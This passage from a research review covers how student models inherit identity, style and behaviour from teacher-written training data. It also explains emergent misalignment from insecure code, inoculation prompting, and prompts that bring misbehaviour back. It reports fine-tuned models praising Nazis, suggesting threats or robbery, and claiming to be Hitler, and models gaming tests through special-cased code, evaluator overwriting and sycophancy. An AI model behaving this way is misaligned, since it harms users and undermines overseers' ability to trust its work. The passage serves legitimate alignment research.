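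The pretrained OLMo-3-32B identified as GPT in 25.6% of its answers before this training and in 70.5% after training on GPT-4o's answers. If GPT-4o always identifies as GPT, the transfer ratio is 0.60. But training on human-written answers to the same questions also raised the rate, to 45.5%, so only 25 percentage points of the increase can be due to GPT-4o's text. Claude Sonnet 4's text had a clearer effect. After training on it, OLMo identified as Claude in 52.8% of answers, compared with 2.8% after training on the human-written answers. Text from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect.

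This probably happens because the student already associates certain styles with certain names. Recent pretraining data contain a lot of text by chat models, often labelled with the model's name, and ChatGPT's name appears 62.8 million times in OLMo 3's data. Among the nine pretrained models tested, the effect was larger in those with more recent data. The students also tended to name older, better-known models from the teacher's family, which fits an association learned in pretraining.

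To test whether the students picked up Claude's identity from its writing style, the researcher had another model rewrite Claude's answers in crude "caveman" English without formatting. This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three students. In the third, DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect fell from 66 points to 28, so that model may also have responded to the content of the answers.

A student model can adopt its teacher's name without adopting its values. After training on Claude's answers, a large Qwen model identified as Claude in 40.3% of its answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human-written ones. But it still took the Chinese government's side on sensitive questions far more often than Claude did. In all five of its answers about Taiwan, it called the island an inalienable part of China, while Claude Sonnet 4 described the island's status as contested. The researcher ran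 each training setup only once and regards the test as preliminary. Training on 1,000 everyday answers may also not be enough to change political stances.

Other researchers separated the model that writes the text from the model whose style it imitates. They had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another, either by name or from three anonymous examples, and trained three students on each resulting dataset, for 36 runs in all. On average, students claimed to be the writer 17.7 points more often than students trained on human-written answers did. They claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often than students trained on the writer's ordinary answers did.

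The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the three writers, and it identified 82.1% of unseen answers correctly. Imitation raised the classifier's score for the imitated model by 13.7 points in the teachers' answers and 10.6 points in the students' answers to neutral prompts. The students therefore picked up about 78% of the shift in style, but hardly any of the identity that might be expected to come with it.

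The imitation was incomplete, though. In 35 of the 36 runs, the classifier still gave the student's writing its highest score for the actual writer, so a student might be naming the model it resembles most. But students whose style shifted further towards the imitated model were no more likely to claim its identity. A partial exception was DeepSeek-V3.1, which identified more often as Claude when Gemini had imitated Claude.

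The researchers are confident that the students' claimed identity did not simply follow their writing style, but less sure why. They suggest that a subtler trace of the writer survives the imitation, perhaps in the content, and that their classifiers can't isolate it. The 17.7 points overstate the effect of a particular teacher, because human-written answers suppressed the students' existing identities more than AI-written ones did, and one of the students, GPT-OSS, already called itself GPT.

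### Worse reasoning in a borrowed style

Copying another model's style can make a student worse at tasks unrelated to its training data. One group of researchers trained several students on other models' answers to general chat prompts. Most students kept their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test and an instruction-following test, but some did much worse on mathematics problems that require long reasoning. Removing the few mathematics problems from the training prompts made no difference.

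Qwen students got worse even when they were trained on answers from stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the harm doesn't require a weak teacher. The text being improbable to the student doesn't explain the harm alone either, because lists of numbers written by a teacher were even less probable than its chat answers but did much less harm.

General damage to the weights is also unlikely to be why the students reasoned worse. The researchers trained each student on a mixture of its own answers and the teacher's, with a different label for each. Afterwards, the students reasoned as well as before under the label for their own answers and worse only under the label for the teacher's.

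The researchers think the student adopts the teacher's way of reasoning but is bad at it, because reinforcement learning only gave the student practice in its own way. For example, Qwen models usually format their solutions with mathematical typesetting and headings, but they stopped doing so after training on answers from a small Llama model, which seldom formats chat answers this way.

If the ability is still there, moving the student back towards its old style should recover it. The researchers started the trained Qwen's answers with text that Qwen had written before the training, and its scores improved. To check whether these openings would help any model, they also gave them to Llama models, whose scores rose much more slowly. Briefly training the student on answers it had given to general chat prompts before the training usually restored most of its performance, although those answers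 had nothing to do with the tests. The researchers consider this even stronger evidence that the ability was still there.

Style may not explain all of the loss. When the researchers gave the original and trained versions of one Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem, the gap between them narrowed but did not close. Training a model on its own answers in pirate speech also hardly affected its mathematics, although pirate speech is surely an unfamiliar style. An explanation based on style therefore has to distinguish vocabulary from habits of reasoning, such as which steps to write out and when to check them. That distinction is plausible, since a model that talks like a pirate could keep its usual steps, but the experiments don't isolate those habits.

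*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) tries to cause such a loss on purpose by changing a teacher's style so that its text is less useful for training students. Not every unusual style works, and the paper abandoned a question-and-answer format because it was hard to impose on the teacher or didn't harm the student enough.

A developer could also check in advance whether a teacher's reasoning suits a particular student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes showing the student part of a correct solution and counting how often it completes the rest. If it rarely does, the solution may be poor training material for it, even if the solution is correct and comes from a strong teacher.

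### Corrections in the student's own style

One remedy is to keep the teacher's decisions but express them in the student's style. *TraceForge* (2026) trains a generator to write reasoning in the style of the student's model family, while a second model learns to distinguish the generator's output from genuine examples. In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), the teacher corrects the student's own work. The students are small agents that browse websites to complete tasks, and the teacher is GPT-5.5, which supplies only text.

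The student first trains on the teacher's successful attempts, then tries the tasks itself. For each failure, the teacher finds the earliest wrong step and rewrites the student's reasoning, plan, notes and action from that step on. At each step, the teacher sees the page the student saw, along with examples of the student's writing from successful attempts. The student then trains on the corrected attempts.

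Ishmam and Marino measure how far a correction is from the student's own writing by taking the average negative log-probability the student assigns to the correction's tokens and subtracting the same average for the student's own text. When the teacher wrote in its own style, most of the difference came from the reasoning. The corrected action, such as which button to click, was much closer to what the student might have written and contributed only a few percent of the training loss. Ordinary SFT would therefore mostly train the student to copy the teacher's wording.

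Ishmam and Marino also change the loss to give more weight to the reasoning sentences that matter more for the corrected action. They measure this by deleting each sentence in turn and checking how much the student's probability of that action falls. A KL penalty keeps the student's reasoning near its earlier style while leaving the action free to change.

The table gives the success rates of Qwen3.5-4B after training with this loss on different kinds of correction. The standard errors are between 2 and 3 points.

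| Who corrects the failed attempt | Style of the correction | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Student's, from examples | 41.1 |
| Teacher | Teacher's | 33.0 |
| Teacher | Student's, after the student rewrites it | 25.9 |
| Student | Student's | 24.3 |
| Teacher takes over and finishes the task | Teacher's | 17.5 |

The student's style helps only if the teacher writes the correction. When the student rewrote the teacher's text, it probably damaged the reasoning, and when it corrected its own failures, it couldn't reliably tell which decisions had been wrong. The untrained student succeeded in 1.0% of tasks and the teacher in 70.9%, so the best version has a transfer ratio of 0.57, compared with 0.46 for corrections in the teacher's style. The choice of teacher mattered about as much as the choice of style. With the same prompts and examples, corrections by Claude Opus 5 led to a 33.3%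 success rate, and those by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model led to 26.9%.

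## Insecure code learned without the request behind it

A teacher may behave in a certain way only because someone asked it to. If the training text leaves out the request, the behaviour appears as a response to an ordinary prompt, and the student can learn it as a default. Developers rely on this in character training, where they delete the constitution from the prompt so that the student plays the character without being asked. Deleting a request can also teach a student to do things that its teacher would rarely do unprompted.

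Suppose a teacher model adds a security hole to its code 95% of the time when asked to and 1% of the time otherwise. A student model that initially never adds security holes trains on the code the teacher wrote when asked for one, with the request deleted from the prompts. The student learns to add a hole in 95% of ordinary tasks. Its transfer ratio is 1 if we measure the teacher on prompts with the request, and 95 if we measure the teacher on ordinary tasks.

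### From insecure code to broad misalignment

In this example only the code changes, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment*, later published in *Nature*, that training on insecure code can change much more. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python help, each answered with vulnerable code. The users never asked for insecure code and the answers never warned them about it, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). The examples came from an earlier dataset by Hubinger and colleagues. A language model prompted to be incorrect had written the answers, according to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025).

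The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly or what it would wish for. Some of its answers praised Nazis, stated falsehoods or gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards for the interesting behaviour they brought out. The 6% is therefore the better estimate of how often the model misbehaves on questions of this general kind.

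Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, using 240 unfinished sentences that don't invite a harmful ending. GPT-4o's misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points. Among the open models, only the two largest instruction-tuned ones, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly more misaligned than copies trained on secure code in both training runs. Three others did so in one run, and seven in neither. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the DeepSeek copy trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

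### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the original requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on secure programming. Neither dataset made the models broadly misaligned.

The second control uses the same answers that caused the misalignment and changes only the request, so the request must account for the difference in results. Betley and colleagues suggest that a helpful assistant might well write vulnerable code for a teacher who needs examples, whereas giving it to an unsuspecting user implies bad intentions.

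Dubiński and colleagues later found that the control models, trained on the classroom data, could still give misaligned answers when prompts resembled that data. They wrapped the unrelated questions in text about preparing materials for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate. GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom data then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with almost never without the added text. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the added text. Restoring the request therefore removes most of the broad change in behavior, but part of it remains in some models.

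### How good a case of divergence this is

The student diverges from its teacher in the sense that it imitates a narrow slice of the teacher's output and takes on a character that the teacher, as far as anyone knows, doesn't generally show. But Betley and colleagues were studying how a narrow fault generalises, not how faithfully a student copies. They selected only vulnerable code, and the published comparisons don't show how the model that wrote the code answers the unrelated questions.

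Wang and colleagues' version makes the comparison easier, because GPT-4o was both teacher and student. They had it write correct and incorrect answers in several domains, including health, law and car maintenance, then trained copies of it on each set. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned, and this happened in every domain. After training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank as one way to make money quickly.

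The transfer ratio cannot be calculated here. If the teacher is GPT-4o without the request, its level equals the starting level, so the denominator is zero. If the teacher is GPT-4o with the request, its level is unknown. An instruction to give bad medical advice might also make a model more malicious on other subjects, and a student that learned this from the answers would be a faithful copy of the prompted model.

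Wang and colleagues raise this possibility. They also trained models without teacher-written answers, using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model became misaligned in many of the domains. Emergent misalignment therefore does not require text from a prompted teacher, although such text may still contribute to it in SFT.

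### The persona explanation

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, argued in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that an assistant who sabotages code but is otherwise kind and honest would be a very strange person. Pretraining text contains few such people and many who are bad in general, so the model is more likely to adopt a generally bad character.

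An invented calculation shows how this accounts for both the main result and the classroom control. Suppose three characters could have written the training answers:

| Character | Probability before training | Writes vulnerable code unasked | Writes it for a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 99.9% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Malicious in general | 0.1% | 50% | 90% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.001% | 50% | 90% |

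By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies a character's probability by the chance that the character would write it, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Ten examples of insecure code that the user didn't request practically rule out the helpful character. The two malicious characters are equally likely to write the examples, so their ratio stays at 100 to 1 and the general one ends up with about 99%. When the user asks for the insecure code to use in a class, all three characters are equally likely to write it, so the helpful one keeps its 99.9%.

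Gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, and neural networks can learn very specific behaviours. Evans acknowledged that there is no full explanation of why they don't do so here.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into many features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm, which may be related to the sarcastic student that judges rated as misaligned after character training.

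Open models give similar results. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four open models. This raised misalignment rates to as high as 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

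Perhaps the best behavioural evidence comes from training data that contains no bad behaviour. In an experiment that Evans described to Qureshi, researchers trained a model on 90 harmless answers, on topics like favourite music, that together matched Hitler's biography. The model began to call itself Adolf Hitler and expressed his political views, although no training answer was about politics.

Other results fit the persona account less well. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found some emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It is hard to see why an evil character would best explain such tastes. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the account doesn't predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character will explain all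 of the model's behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes a shift towards a harmful character from damage to the model's ability to keep characters apart, and proposes an experiment to separate the two.

### Rival explanations

A second account is that training finds a general tendency to misbehave more easily than one confined to the training task. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A model can learn the narrow solution, but ordinary training doesn't favour it. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier post on the same work, models trained with a KL penalty that preserved behaviour in other domains gave bad medical advice but otherwise answered normally. This account may complement the persona account more than it competes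 with it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that the general solution is easy to reach because the model already represents characters who misbehave in general.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) questions whether the spread is surprising, given how the base model represents the training data. It compares these representations with the model's representations of other material, since material that seems unrelated to a person may be represented similarly in the model.

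Schreiber and Goldstein attribute emergent misalignment to excessive training. It appeared in seven of their training runs on open models. In five of these, they could stop training after the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task but before it became significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached that point after 8 of 40 steps. This finding is useful to developers and shows when the misalignment appears, but it doesn't explain why the misalignment takes the form it does. A model stopped at that point may also have already changed in ways the comparison misses. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, though the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did not.

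They also found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, which suggests that training on insecure code weakens the effects of earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a general explanation, because a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after SFT on incorrect answers as the ordinary version did.

### Putting the request back

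If a missing request causes the problem, a developer can add one. Tan and colleagues put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt of every training example, then tested the trained model without it. They call this inoculation prompting. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it cut misaligned answers in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. The same sentence worked for models trained on examples of cheating at tasks and on the unpopular tastes.

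A simpler experiment shows how selective the method is. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with ordinary letters.

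Tan and colleagues propose that the added prompt makes the training answers less surprising, so the model learns less from them. The gradient from on-policy distillation, p(v) − q(v), illustrates this. In SFT on a fixed answer, q is 1 for each token in the answer. If the model gives the first token of a malicious reply a probability of 2%, the upward push on that token's score is 0.98. If a prompt has raised the probability to 90%, the push is 0.10.

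An inoculation prompt has to describe the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the model's code prevented emergent misalignment, while a very similar prompt that mentioned only writing code did not. Models inoculated with the "evil assistant" prompt still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, possibly because it describes malice rather than the coding fault.

A separate paper with the same short title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tried instructions such as telling the model to hard-code a solution that passes the tests. It reports less of the unwanted behaviour across four settings. The method can also work with reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models were trained with a prompt that described a loophole in a number puzzle, and they exploited it nearly 100% of the time. They almost never did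 so when the test prompt left out that instruction.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

An inoculated model may have learned the behaviour and associated it with the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 models that had trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" prompt. The models also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did.

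The results for the Hitler data were more extreme. The biographical answers had a distinctive format and made up only a small part of the training set. When asked for its name in that format, GPT-4.1 answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. Inoculation with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. With the same prompt at test time, the rate was close to 100%, well above the level without inoculation. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the Hitler answers back in some models. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, so these figures show only that this can happen.

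The source of the training answers also matters. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious falsehoods, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. When later given that prompt with unrelated questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had been trained on its own falsehoods and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. Using the student's own text also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Across a range of datasets, misaligned answers became more common as the training text became less probable under the student model, which makes inoculation riskier when the text comes from a different teacher.

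*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that bring the behaviour back tend to produce activations close to those produced by the inoculation prompt, and that this similarity predicts the behaviour's return better than the wording does. A prompt's meaning does little to prevent this. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented token in its inoculation prompts, and prompts that negated those inoculation prompts often still raised misalignment. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested a stratified form of inoculation on six kinds of prompt that don't ask for the unwanted trait. The trait's estimated leakage was lower than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and clearly lower in 33.

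Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, another remedy, has the same weakness as inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code. The student had apparently learned to give misaligned answers under a condition that nobody wrote into the data.

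### Filtered answers from a prompted teacher

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a post by Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, shows that filtering out a prompted teacher's bad answers can fail. GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that each included one wrong test, which code could pass only by treating it as a special case. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests anyway, and it cheated by writing such a special case 28% of the time.

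The researchers kept 146 solutions, all honest, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without the system prompt. The model cheated more often after this training than before it. When they left the prompt in the training data, training on the same solutions made the model cheat less.

The solutions were honest, but the reasoning behind them still showed the influence of the prompt. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, and 32% included an intention to pass the tests. With the prompt deleted from the training data, the student learned to think about the tests without being asked, much as mild traces might survive a filter in the Gemini experiments. Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because the data also affected other OpenAI models. Cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before the training. In every model, it was higher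 than after training with the prompt left in.

Some readers doubted that the data were free of cheating. One of the researchers replied that she had checked many of the solutions by hand and removed two or three special cases that the automatic judge had missed. Another reader suggested training on the final code alone to test whether the effect comes from the reasoning. The researcher agreed that this would be valuable.

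The opposite change to the prompt can protect a student. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method that generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains the model to give those answers under prompts that permit it. The method kept models from learning to overwrite the function that evaluates their code, write special cases for incorrect tests, or be sycophantic.
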